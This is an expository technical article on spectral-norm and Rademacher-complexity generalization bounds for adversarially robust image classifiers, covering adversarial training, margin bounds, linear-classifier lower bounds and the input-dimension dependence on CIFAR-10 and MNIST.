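# Spectral-norm generalization bounds for adversarially robust learning

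## What is the robust generalization gap, and what do spectral-norm bounds say without an adversary?

A generalization bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data. One family of such bounds for neural networks depends on the spectral norm of each weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The best-known of these bounds date from 2017 and concern ordinary classification, where test inputs are not altered. Several groups have since extended them to adversarially robust learning, where an adversary may alter every input slightly before it reaches the network. The extension matters because networks trained to withstand such alterations often do so on their training data but fail on new data, far more than ordinary training would suggest.

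### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would alter the network's label. For every network and sample they studied, they found a change that was hard to see. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (pixel values run from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet accuracy stayed at 51%. So the direction of a change matters far more than its size. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that linear classifiers have the same problem, so depth is not the cause.

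Adversarial training is the usual remedy. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two players:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le \varepsilon} \ell(f_\theta(x'),y)\Big].$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights and ℓ for the loss. The adversary picks the worst input x′ within the perturbation radius ε, and the training algorithm picks weights that make this worst loss small. Solving the inner maximisation exactly is impractical for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it by projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts at a random point in the ball around x, takes a step that raises the loss, moves back into the ball if it has left, and repeats. Training then updates the weights as usual, but on the altered inputs. These experiments measure perturbations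 in the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single coordinate. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the radius was 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

### Two risks and two gaps

Suppose that n training examples come independently from an unknown distribution. The standard risk of a classifier f and its training counterpart are

$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big],\qquad R_n(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(f(x_i),y_i),$$

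and the robust versions put the worst case inside the average:

$$\tilde R(f)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(f(x'),y)\Big],\qquad \tilde R_n(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(f(x_i'),y_i).$$

The standard generalization gap is R(f) − R_n(f), and the robust generalization gap is R̃(f) − R̃_n(f). If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the robust risk is the probability that some point within the radius gets the wrong label. Experimenters mostly report accuracies instead of risks. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) measures the gap as robust training accuracy minus robust test accuracy under a stated attack, which is the same difference for this loss. An attack finds only some of the harmful inputs, so the measured robust accuracy is an optimistic estimate of the true one.

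Most of the theory starts from an observation about CIFAR-10. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, report that a residual network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues reaches about 96% robust accuracy on the training set but only 47% on the test set. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, found the same 47%, again about 50 points below training accuracy. Mądry and colleagues report test accuracies of 87.3% on unaltered images, 50.0% against a seven-step attack and 45.8% against a twenty-step attack. The network had clearly learned to classify photographs, but its resistance to attack did not carry over to new photographs.

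On MNIST, by contrast, Schmidt and colleagues saw around 90% robust accuracy and a fairly small gap, so adversarial training does not produce a large gap on every dataset. These figures are also old, and later methods have narrowed the CIFAR-10 gap. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) lists a model with 75.28% robust test accuracy at the same radius, so its gap is at most 25 points. Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023) ask in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* why robust generalization should be so much harder than standard generalization, and that question still applies. To see what norm-based bounds can contribute to an answer, we first need the bounds without an adversary.

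### Margins

A classifier with k classes outputs k scores and predicts the class with the highest. The margin on an example is the score of the correct class minus the best score among the others,

$$M(f(x),y)=f(x)_y-\max_{j\ne y} f(x)_j .$$

If the correct class scores 5 and the highest-scoring other class scores 3, the margin is 2. A negative margin means the input is misclassified. The robust margin is the smallest margin at any point within the perturbation radius of the input.

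Error counts are hard to analyse because a tiny change in the scores can flip an example from right to wrong. The ramp loss replaces this jump with a slope. It equals 1 when the margin M is zero or less, 0 when M is at least γ, and 1 − M/γ in between; with γ = 4, the example above has a loss of ½. Summed over the examples, the ramp loss is at least the error count and at most the number of examples with margin at most γ. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) shows that a change of Euclidean length s in the scores moves the margin by at most 2s. It therefore moves the ramp loss by at most 2s/γ, which is why γ appears in the denominator of every bound below.

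The raw margin is not meaningful by itself, because multiplying the last weight matrix by ten makes every margin ten times larger without changing any prediction. The thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that a bound that divided by the raw margin alone would be false, since rescaling the weights could make it arbitrarily small. The margin has to be measured relative to a quantity that grows with the weights in the same proportion.

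### Three matrix norms and one small matrix

Take

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The spectral norm, written ‖W‖₂, is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. W sends the vector (1, 1), which has length √2, to (3, 9), which has length √90, so it stretches that vector by a factor of √45 ≈ 6.71. This is the largest factor in any direction, so ‖W‖₂ = √45. The smallest is √5 ≈ 2.24, in the direction (1, −1).

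The Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F is the Euclidean length of the matrix's entries written as a single vector, which here is √(9 + 16 + 25) ≈ 7.07.

The (2,1) norm adds up the Euclidean lengths of a matrix's columns. Bartlett and colleagues apply it to the transposed matrix, so their bound sums over the rows of W, which here gives 3 + √41 ≈ 9.40. Summing over the columns would give 5 + 5 = 10. Each row holds the incoming weights of one unit, so ‖Wᵀ‖₂,₁ is the sum of the lengths of the weight vectors of all units in a layer.

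For an h × h matrix these norms always come in the same order:

$$\|W\|_2\le\|W\|_F\le\|W^\top\|_{2,1}\le\sqrt h\,\|W\|_F .$$

Their ratios do not depend on the scale of the weights. If a layer has only one unit with nonzero weights, both ‖W‖_F/‖W‖₂ and ‖Wᵀ‖₂,₁/‖W‖₂ equal 1. If the layer is a rotation, which scales all directions equally, they equal √h and h, respectively.

### Why the norms multiply

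A plain network of depth L computes f(x) = W_L φ(W_{L−1} φ(… φ(W₁x))), where φ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Now change the input by r. The first matrix turns the change into W₁r, of length at most ‖W₁‖₂‖r‖. The ReLU cannot lengthen it, since two numbers never move apart when negative values become zero. The second matrix stretches what it receives by at most ‖W₂‖₂, and so on up the network:

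$$\|f(x+r)-f(x)\|\;\le\;\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{L}\|W_i\|_2\Big)\,\|r\| .$$

Szegedy and colleagues made this argument in 2013 to explain adversarial examples. They also computed the norms of the eight layers of AlexNet, an image classifier. The norms range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is roughly 790,000, ignoring the network's normalisation layers.

The product of the layers' norms is an upper limit, and often a very loose one. A network reaches it only if the direction each layer stretches most comes out as the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and deletes the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has norm 2, so the product is 4, but the output is always zero. Szegedy and colleagues warn that a large product does not prove that adversarial examples exist, though a small one rules them out. If the product is P and the margin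 at x is m, no change of Euclidean length below m/(2P) can flip the label. With P near 790,000, that length is about m/1,580,000, so the guarantee is of little use.

The product therefore links a network's scores to its stability on a single input. Bartlett and colleagues also noticed this connection. On CIFAR-10, uniform noise at scale 0.15 flipped the labels of 5.86% of the 100 images with the lowest margins, compared with 0.04% for images with high margins. Random noise is a much weaker test than an adversary.

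### From a class of functions to a bound on the gap

A trained network depends on its training data, so its training loss is not a fair sample of its loss in general. The standard way out is to bound the gap for every function in some class at once, whichever one the training happens to select. The price depends on how rich the class is, and Rademacher complexity is one measure of richness. For a class H and a sample z₁, …, z_n,

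$$\mathrm{Rad}(H)=\frac1n\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\sup_{h\in H}\sum_{i=1}^n s_i\,h(z_i)\Big],$$

where each sign s_i is +1 or −1 by the toss of a fair coin. The tosses are pure noise, and the formula measures how well the best function in the class can match them. A class with a single function scores zero. If the class contains every possible pattern of zeros and ones on the sample, there is always a function that is 1 exactly where the coin gave +1, and the class scores ½.

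Let F be a class of networks and ℓ_F the class of their losses, with values between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample, every f in F satisfies

$$R(f)\;\le\;R_n(f)+2\,\mathrm{Rad}(\ell_F)+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

The random signs enter the proof through an imaginary second sample that stands in for new data. Swapping an example with its counterpart in the other sample doesn't change the joint distribution, so the difference between the two averages behaves like a sum with random signs. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and δ = 0.01, the last term is only about 0.022, or two percentage points, so the bound on the gap depends mainly on the complexity. A complexity of ½ makes the bound vacuous, and networks of ordinary size can fit even random labels, so the class has to be restricted. Spectral-norm bounds do this by limiting the norms of the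 weights.

This theorem does not require the ordinary loss, so Yin and colleagues substitute the robust loss and obtain the same inequality for the robust gap, with the adversarial Rademacher complexity replacing the ordinary one. The adversarial complexity is difficult to compute, but they prove that for linear classifiers it is never smaller than the ordinary complexity.

Even the ordinary Rademacher complexity of a deep network is hard to compute directly, but it can be bounded using covering numbers. The covering number N(H, τ) is the smallest number of functions needed so that every member of H lies within distance τ of one of them on the sample. A finite set of N losses between 0 and 1 has Rademacher complexity at most √(2 ln N / n), so one can replace each function with its nearest representative and add the approximation error to the bound. Dudley's entropy integral, a standard tool,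 combines coarse and fine approximations to get a tighter bound. Because the bound depends on N only through its logarithm, it can remain useful even when N is very large.

A PAC-Bayes bound takes another route. Instead of one network with weights w, consider the random network with weights w + u, where u is noise. Fix a distribution P over weights before seeing any data. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, start from the known result that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

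$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[R(f_{w+u})\big]\le \mathbb{E}_u\big[R_n(f_{w+u})\big]+2\sqrt{\frac{2\big(\mathrm{KL}(w+u\,\|\,P)+\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}\big)}{n-1}} .$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of the noisy trained weights is from P. If P and the noise are both Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, the divergence is ‖w‖²/(2σ²). More noise makes the divergence smaller but the network less accurate, so the argument depends on how much noise the network can tolerate.

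### The bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky

Write R̂_γ(f) for the fraction of training examples with margin at most γ, and let no input be longer than B. For ReLU networks, the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues is that with probability at least 1 − δ, for every network and every γ > 0 at once,

$$\Pr[\text{error}]\;\le\;\hat R_\gamma(f)+\tilde O\!\left(\frac{B\,S(f)\,\ln(\max\{d,h\})}{\gamma\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right),$$

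$$S(f)=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^L\|W_i\|_2\Big)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^L\Big(\frac{\|W_i^\top\|_{2,1}}{\|W_i\|_2}\Big)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}.$$

The symbol Õ hides constants and logarithms. S(f) is the spectral complexity as these authors define it. Their full version can measure each weight matrix by its distance from a fixed reference matrix, such as the identity for residual networks. The version here sets the reference to zero.

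The first term, R̂_γ(f), penalizes training examples that the network misclassifies or classifies correctly by too small a margin. A larger γ raises this term and lowers the rest of the bound. Since the theorem holds for all γ simultaneously, one can choose the best value after training. The factor B/√n makes the second term grow with the norm of the inputs, and halving that term takes four times as much data. The product of spectral norms divided by γ measures the network's worst-case stretch relative to the margin. This ratio solves the rescaling problem because multiplying the weights by a constant changes the stretch and the margin by the same factor.

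The sum corrects for how many units each layer effectively uses. When all L layers have the same ratio q = ‖Wᵀ‖₂,₁/‖W‖₂, the sum with its outer power equals L^{3/2}q, where q is between 1 and h for h × h matrices. So although depth and width appear explicitly only in logarithms, both can also affect the bound through the norms. Depth can have a large effect through the product of spectral norms, since ten layers of norm 2 contribute a factor of 1,024.

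The proof approximates the network one layer at a time. It starts with a finite list of matrices such that, for any allowed first weight matrix, some matrix in the list gives nearly the same outputs on the training set. For each matrix in this list, it then lists approximations to the second weight matrix, applied to the approximate outputs of the first layer, and continues this way through the remaining layers. An error made in one layer grows by at most the product of the spectral norms of the layers above it. The lengths of the lists multiply, so their logarithms add. Dividing the permitted error among the layers to minimize this sum produces the powers 2/3 and 3/2.

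Bartlett and colleagues prove that the Rademacher complexity of networks limited only by the product of norms must grow at least in proportion to that product, so any upper bound on that complexity must too. Their lower bound does not contain the sum of ratios, so it might be possible to reduce that part of the upper bound.

### The bound of Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro

In the same notation, the theorem of Neyshabur and colleagues is that with probability at least 1 − δ, for all weights,

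$$\Pr[\text{error}]\le\hat R_\gamma(f)+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{B^2L^2h\ln(Lh)\,\Phi(f)+\ln\frac{Ln}{\delta}}{\gamma^2 n}}\right),\qquad \Phi(f)=\prod_{i=1}^L\|W_i\|_2^2\,\sum_{i=1}^L\frac{\|W_i\|_F^2}{\|W_i\|_2^2}.$$

Xiao and colleagues call Φ(f) the spectral complexity, so this literature uses the name for two different formulas. Φ contains squared norms where S does not, because here the square root comes last.

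The idea of the proof is to perturb the weights and see how far the scores move. If the noise U_i in each layer has spectral norm at most ‖W_i‖₂/L, then for every permitted input

$$\|f_{w+u}(x)-f_w(x)\|\;\le\;e\,B\,\Big(\prod_{i=1}^L\|W_i\|_2\Big)\sum_{i=1}^L\frac{\|U_i\|_2}{\|W_i\|_2},$$

with e ≈ 2.718. Suppose that, with probability at least ½, the noise moves no score by as much as γ/4. Then the difference between two scores moves by less than γ/2, and a guarantee for such noisy networks carries over to the original one at the cost of a margin. It remains to choose the largest σ that the condition allows and to insert it in ‖w‖²/(2σ²).

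Each factor in the theorem comes from this calculation. A Gaussian noise matrix of width h has spectral norm of order σ√(h ln(Lh)), which gives h ln(Lh) after squaring. The effects of L such matrices add up, which gives L² after squaring. The Frobenius norms come from ‖w‖², the squared length of the vector of all the weights. B and the product of spectral norms come from the perturbation inequality, and γ comes from the condition on the scores.

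The proof is much shorter than the covering argument, but the bound is never better than the final version of Bartlett's, as both groups acknowledge. An earlier version of Bartlett's bound used the sum of all absolute weights instead of the (2,1) norm, and then either bound could be the smaller one. The two bounds agree, up to constants and logarithms, when every layer has the same norms and every unit's incoming weight vector has the same Euclidean norm.

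As a made-up example, suppose L = 5, h = 500, n = 50,000 and ‖W_i‖_F = 5‖W_i‖₂ in every layer, and assume, very generously, that B times the product of spectral norms is at most γ. Without constants and logarithms, the complexity term is L^{3/2}√h · 5/√n ≈ 5.6. The classical bound, which counts parameters through the VC dimension, gives Lh/√n ≈ 11.2. The norm-based bound is half as large, but it still guarantees nothing, since an error rate can never exceed 1.

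Bartlett and colleagues therefore used their theorem to make comparisons rather than to compute a numerical guarantee. They trained a version of AlexNet without regularisation on CIFAR-10, once with the true labels and once with random ones. The raw margins looked much alike in both cases. After division by the spectral complexity and the size of the data, the margins were clearly smaller under random labels, as they should be for a harder task. The product of spectral norms also tracked the difference between test and training error, but it kept growing after that difference levelled off. Dividing the product by the margin removed this growth.

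Without an adversary, the input dimension d hardly appears in these bounds, which depend instead on the input's Euclidean length B. In the bound of Bartlett and colleagues, d appears only inside a logarithm. The bound of Neyshabur and colleagues does not contain d, but they assume every weight matrix is at most h × h, so h must be at least d.

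## How much do input dimension and perturbation radius add?

An adversary who may change every input coordinate by up to ε can make a larger total change when there are more coordinates. The effect is easiest to see in linear classifiers, where the worst perturbation has a simple formula. Yin and colleagues used this formula to find the adversarial complexity up to a constant factor.

### What an attack takes from a linear margin

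With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a linear classifier needs only one score, ⟨w, x⟩ = Σ w_j x_j. It predicts the sign of the score, and y⟨w, x⟩ plays the part of the margin. Suppose the adversary adds a vector v whose coordinates all lie between −ε and ε. This changes the margin by the sum of the terms y w_j v_j, and the adversary can choose each term separately. The best choice is to set v_j to ε or −ε, whichever makes the term negative, so coordinate j takes ε|w_j| off the margin. Altogether

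$$\min_{\|v\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} y\langle w,x+v\rangle \;=\; y\langle w,x\rangle-\varepsilon\|w\|_1,$$

where ‖w‖₁, the ℓ1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

An ℓ∞ attack of radius ε = 0.1 lowers every margin of the linear classifier w = (3, −4) by ε‖w‖₁ = 0.7. It lowers the margins of (5, 0), which has the same Euclidean length, by only 0.5. In d dimensions, weight vectors of Euclidean length 1 have ℓ1 norms between 1, when a single weight is nonzero, and √d, when all the weights have the same size. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so d = 3,072 and √d is about 55. For a given Euclidean length, the attack therefore lowers margins most when the classifier spreads its weight evenly over many pixels.

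With k classes, the same calculation applies to the correct class and each other class. If w_y and w_j are their weight vectors, the attack reduces the difference between their scores by ε‖w_y − w_j‖₁. The robust margin is the smallest difference that remains.

### The two-sided bound

Let ‖w‖_p = (Σ|w_j|^p)^{1/p}, and consider all linear classifiers with ‖w‖_p ≤ W, where W is now a number and not a matrix. Let q be the exponent for which 1/p + 1/q = 1. So p = 2 gives q = 2, and p = 1 gives q = ∞, in which case 1/q is zero. Write F for the class of ordinary margins of these classifiers and F̃ for the class of their robust margins under an ℓ∞ attack. Yin and colleagues prove that, for some universal constant c between 0 and 1,

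$$\max\Big\{\mathrm{Rad}(F),\;c\,\frac{\varepsilon W d^{1/q}}{\sqrt n}\Big\}\;\le\;\mathrm{Rad}(\tilde F)\;\le\;\mathrm{Rad}(F)+\frac{\varepsilon W d^{1/q}}{\sqrt n}.$$

F̃ is a class of margins, but the generalization theorem uses the complexity of the losses. Since the ramp loss has slope at most 1/γ, a standard contraction inequality shows that the complexity of the robust losses is at most Rad(F̃)/γ.

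Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, give a short proof with explicit constants. By the margin formula,

$$\mathrm{Rad}(\tilde F)=\frac1n\,\mathbb{E}_s\sup_{\|w\|_p\le W}\Big[\langle w,u\rangle-\varepsilon T\|w\|_1\Big],\qquad u=\sum_{i=1}^n s_iy_ix_i,\quad T=\sum_{i=1}^n s_i .$$

T is the excess of heads over tails in n coin tosses. The average of |T| is at most √n and, by Khintchine's inequality, at least √(n/2). The proof also uses the largest value of ‖w‖₁ when ‖w‖_p ≤ W, which is W d^{1/q}. A vector with d equal weights attains it.

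For the upper bound, we take the supremum over w separately for each of the two terms in the bracket, which can only raise the total. The supremum of ⟨w, u⟩ contributes exactly Rad(F), because a random sign multiplied by a label is still a random sign. The supremum of −εT‖w‖₁ is zero when T is positive, since w = 0 is allowed, and ε|T|W d^{1/q} when T is negative. T is negative half the time, so after division by n this term contributes at most εW d^{1/q}/(2√n), which is half of what the theorem allows.

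The lower bound uses symmetry. Reversing every coin toss turns u into −u and T into −T without changing any probability. Replacing w by −w changes the sign of ⟨w, u⟩ but leaves ‖w‖₁ alone. Hence the expected supremum is the same for all three of these expressions:

$$\langle w,u\rangle-\varepsilon T\|w\|_1,\qquad \langle w,u\rangle+\varepsilon T\|w\|_1,\qquad -\langle w,u\rangle+\varepsilon T\|w\|_1 .$$

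The average of two suprema is at least the supremum of the average. Averaging the first pair cancels the terms with T and leaves ⟨w, u⟩, so Rad(F̃) ≥ Rad(F). Averaging the last pair cancels ⟨w, u⟩ and leaves εT‖w‖₁, whose expected supremum is εW d^{1/q} times half the average of |T|. This proves the theorem with c = 1/(2√2) ≈ 0.35.

Yin and colleagues instead use a closed formula for the supremum. They treat the formula as exact, but it is only an upper bound when εT exceeds the absolute value of some coordinate of u. For example, in one dimension with u = 1, εT = 2 and W = 1, the supremum of w − 2|w| is 0, while the formula gives 1. The theorem still holds because the symmetry argument does not use the formula.

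### What the extra term pays for

The attack lowers all of a classifier's margins by the same amount, which grows with ‖w‖₁. This makes the class richer because of T. When tails outnumber heads, lowering all the margins together correlates with the tosses, so the supremum favors a large ‖w‖₁. When heads outnumber tails, it favors a small one. If each classifier instead had an intercept that subtracted a freely chosen number between 0 and εW d^{1/q} from all its margins, the complexity would rise by exactly the amount in the upper bound. An ℓ∞ adversary therefore adds no more complexity to a linear class than one extra parameter with that range would.

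Khim and Loh (2018), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, found the upper bound independently and at the same time. They allow an attack in any ℓp norm, and they limit the Euclidean norm of the weights and the norm that governs the attack separately. For an ℓ∞ attack, with ‖w‖₂ ≤ M₂, ‖w‖₁ ≤ M₁ and inputs no longer than B, their complexity bound is

$$\frac{M_2B}{\sqrt n}+\frac{\varepsilon M_1}{2\sqrt n}.$$

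Khim and Loh's bound does not contain the input dimension d, and its extra term shrinks with the sample size n at the usual rate, so they conclude that adversarial perturbations have only a limited effect on generalization. Yin and colleagues regard the same term as evidence that robust generalization is hard. The two groups disagree less than they appear to, because if the Euclidean norm is known only to be at most M₂, the ℓ1 norm can be as large as M₂√d, which makes the bound depend on d again. Khim and Loh have no lower bound, so their work could not settle whether the extra term was necessary.

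Their bound for the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), separates two effects of the perturbation radius ε. The radius adds to the complexity term, and it raises the training loss by at most ε‖w‖₁ times the fraction of training points that have a positive hinge loss under attack. This increase in training loss is zero for a classifier that keeps a robust margin of at least 1 on all its training data. Only the complexity term relates to the gap between training and test loss.

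*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) restates the linear result for general norms and proposes another measure, concave complexity, based on how far the loss can rise when the data move a given distance. An attack does not increase the concave complexity of a linear class, again because it shifts all of a classifier's margins equally. Chu considers this result closer to the truth. But the corresponding generalization bound must account for the distance between the sample and the true distribution, which shrinks only like n^{−1/d} in high dimension. With 50,000 images and d = 3,072, n^{−1/d} is still above 0.99, so more data would hardly tighten the bound.

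### Other attacks and other weight norms

The formula for the lost margin has a counterpart for every attack norm. If the adversary's perturbation has ℓ_a norm at most ε, the margin falls by ε‖w‖_{a*}, where 1/a + 1/a* = 1. An attack of Euclidean length ε takes off ε‖w‖₂, because its best direction is along w itself. Awasthi and colleagues carry the two-sided bound over to this general case. For weights with ‖w‖_p ≤ W, the factor d^{1/q} becomes

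$$\max\big(d^{\,1-1/a-1/p},\,1\big),$$

and the constants are the ones in the proof above, ½ in the upper bound and 1/(2√2) in the lower.

| Attack norm | Norm that limits the weights | Margin lost | Exponent of d | Factor at d = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ε‖w‖₁ | ½ | 55.4 |
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | ε‖w‖₁ | 0 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | ℓ2 | ε‖w‖₂ | 0 | 1 |

The dependence on dimension disappears whenever 1/a + 1/p ≥ 1, which means that the norm on the weights is at least as large as the norm that determines the lost margin. Awasthi and colleagues therefore recommend regularising with an ℓ_p norm, where p lies between 1 and a*, to defend against an ℓ_a attack. For ℓ∞ attacks, the only option is p = 1, which Yin and colleagues also suggest and test.

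The comparison holds W fixed, but an ℓ1 limit of W admits far fewer classifiers than an ℓ2 limit of W. If a good classifier must draw on all d coordinates about equally, its ℓ1 norm is about √d times its Euclidean norm. Admitting it then requires raising W by that factor, which brings back the √d. The ℓ1 limit helps when a few coordinates suffice, so its value depends on the data. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) studies which regularisation suits which perturbation set in linear models. It adds that the optimisation algorithm or the architecture can favour some norm even without explicit regularisation, and that this can change robustness significantly.

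For k classes, Yin and colleagues prove only an upper bound. When each class's weight vector has ℓ_p norm at most W, the bound's extra term is 2εW k^{3/2} d^{1/q}/(γ√n). The factor k^{3/2} is about 32 for ten classes, but no lower bound shows that this growth with k is unavoidable.

### The lower bound for deep networks

An attack on a single ReLU unit cannot lower an output that is already zero, and it can raise that output only if the perturbation is large enough to activate the unit. Awasthi and colleagues' upper bound for one unit still has the same dimension term as in the linear case. Their lower bound depends on the data. It contains the dimension factor at the usual 1/√n rate if, for evenly spread weights, a fixed fraction of the training points keep the unit active by some margin under attack.

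For networks of any depth, Yin and colleagues consider all ReLU networks with one output whose spectral norms multiply to at most r. Let X be the d × n matrix with the training inputs as its columns. If F̃ is now the class of robust margins of these networks under an ℓ∞ attack, then for a universal constant c > 0

$$\mathrm{Rad}(\tilde F)\;\ge\; c\,r\left(\frac{\|X\|_F}{n}+\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac dn}\right).$$

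The proof uses the fact that the class contains linear classifiers. Bartlett and colleagues had shown that these networks can compute every function ⟨w, x⟩ with ‖w‖₂ ≤ r/2. One such network has two units in its first layer, with weights w and −w. After the ReLU, one unit holds the positive part of the score and the other the negative part. Identity layers pass both numbers up unchanged, and the last layer subtracts one from the other. The first and last layers have spectral norms √2‖w‖₂ and √2, and the identity layers have norm 1, so the product is 2‖w‖₂, which is at most r when ‖w‖₂ ≤ r/2.

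The supremum over the whole class is at least the supremum over these linear members, and the attack has the same effect on a network that computes ⟨w, x⟩ as on the linear classifier. The two-sided theorem therefore applies with p = q = 2 and W = r/2. One lower bound comes from the ordinary complexity, which is at least r‖X‖_F/(2√2 n), and another comes from the adversarial term. The larger bound is at least the average of the two, which gives the sum in the theorem, with c = 1/(8√2) ≈ 0.09 for the constants of Awasthi and colleagues.

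Yin and colleagues contrast this √d with the bound of Bartlett and colleagues, where d appears only in a logarithm. Under an ℓ∞ attack, no argument that uses only the product of the spectral norms can avoid the √d in the complexity of the margins. The proof shows nothing specific to depth, because the dimension dependence comes entirely from linear functions, which deep networks include. It also gives no upper bound, so the true complexity could be much larger.

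### Why this is not a lower bound on a network's gap

As Yin and colleagues note, the Rademacher complexity of a class of losses matches, up to constants, the largest gap between test and training loss that any function in the class is likely to have. A large value means that the class contains a function that generalizes badly, but training may never select that function. The class also contains the network that outputs zero everywhere, whose margins are the same on training and test data at every perturbation radius.

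In the linear proof, the √d factor comes from a function with equal weight on every coordinate. This function enters the proof because it matches random signs, regardless of how well it classifies data. A trained classifier may be very different. If its ℓ1 norm is much smaller than √d times its Euclidean norm, it belongs to a narrower class with a smaller bound.

The contraction inequality gives an upper bound on the complexity of the losses in terms of that of the margins, but it does not turn a lower bound for the margins into one for the losses. Losses between 0 and 1 have complexity at most ½, while the lower bound for robust margins grows without limit as ε grows, so past some radius it cannot also be a lower bound for the losses.

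For the error rate of linear classifiers, the classical bound on the robust generalization gap does not depend on ε. The attack succeeds on an example when y⟨w, x⟩ ≤ ε‖w‖₁. For a given w, the vectors yx that satisfy this condition form a half-space, and changing ε only moves its boundary. The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of points that it can split in every possible way, and for half-spaces in d dimensions it is d + 1. The classical theory therefore bounds the gap in robust error by a constant times √(d/n). Yin and colleagues cite a theorem of Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal that attacks do not increase the VC dimension of linear classifiers, and object that it cannot explain why robust generalization is hard. The objection is fair, but the theorem does rule out one reading of the lower bound, that the robust error gap of a linear classifier must keep growing in proportion to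 ε√d.

### The √d is a length

All the square roots of d above have one origin. A perturbation that changes each of d coordinates by ε has Euclidean length

$$\sqrt{\varepsilon^2+\cdots+\varepsilon^2}=\varepsilon\sqrt d .$$

In two dimensions, the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε is a square with sides of length 2ε, and its corners are ε√2 from the centre. In d dimensions, the corners are ε√d from the centre, while the centres of the faces are still only ε away. The ℓ∞ ball of radius ε therefore contains the Euclidean ball of radius ε and fits inside the Euclidean ball of radius ε√d.

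This gives a rule for converting results between attack norms. A guarantee against all perturbations of Euclidean length up to ε√d also covers ℓ∞ perturbations of size ε. More generally, a perturbation with ℓ_a norm at most ε has Euclidean length at most ε·max(1, d^{1/2−1/a}). The max term is Awasthi and colleagues' factor for p = 2. Spectral norms measure stretch in Euclidean length, so this conversion is the natural way to account for an ℓ∞ attack in a spectral-norm bound.

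The conversion is loose because the larger ball contains many perturbations that the ℓ∞ adversary cannot make. Against a linear classifier, a Euclidean attack of length ε√d reduces the margin by ε√d‖w‖₂, while the ℓ∞ attack reduces it by ε‖w‖₁. These reductions are equal only if all weights have the same magnitude. If the weights look like independent Gaussian draws, ‖w‖₁ is about 0.8√d‖w‖₂, so the Euclidean attack is about 25% stronger. If only 30 of 3,072 weights are nonzero, it is at least ten times stronger. Similarly, *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) reports that ℓ2 attacks produce higher robust errors than ℓ∞ attacks for robustly trained linear classifiers, in the limit where n and d grow in proportion. The paper attributes this to the geometry of the attacks as well as to their budgets.

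### The sizes on CIFAR-10 and MNIST

In the deep lower bound, ‖X‖_F/n equals the root-mean-square length of the training inputs divided by √n. The bound is therefore cr/√n times the sum of two computable lengths, the root-mean-square length of the inputs and the length of the longest perturbation.

For CIFAR-10 at the usual radius of 8/255, ε√d = 0.0314 × 55.4 ≈ 1.74. The root-mean-square length of an image follows from the pixel statistics used to normalise the data. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the three colour channels have means of 0.4914, 0.4822 and 0.4465 and standard deviations of 0.2470, 0.2435 and 0.2616. Each channel's mean squared pixel value is its squared mean plus its variance, which gives 0.302, 0.292 and 0.268, or 0.862 in total. Each channel has 1,024 pixels, so the length is √(1,024 × 0.862) ≈ 29.7.

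MNIST images have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, whose values have mean 0.1307 and standard deviation 0.3081. The images' root-mean-square length is therefore √(784 × 0.112) ≈ 9.4. At the usual radius of 0.3, the longest perturbation has length 0.3 × 28 = 8.4.

| | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Input dimension d | 3,072 | 784 |
| Radius ε (ℓ∞) | 8/255 | 0.3 |
| Longest perturbation, ε√d | 1.74 | 8.4 |
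| Typical image length | 29.7 | 9.4 |
| Perturbation relative to image | 6% | 90% |
| Typical length after centring | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| Perturbation relative to centred image | 13% | 97% |

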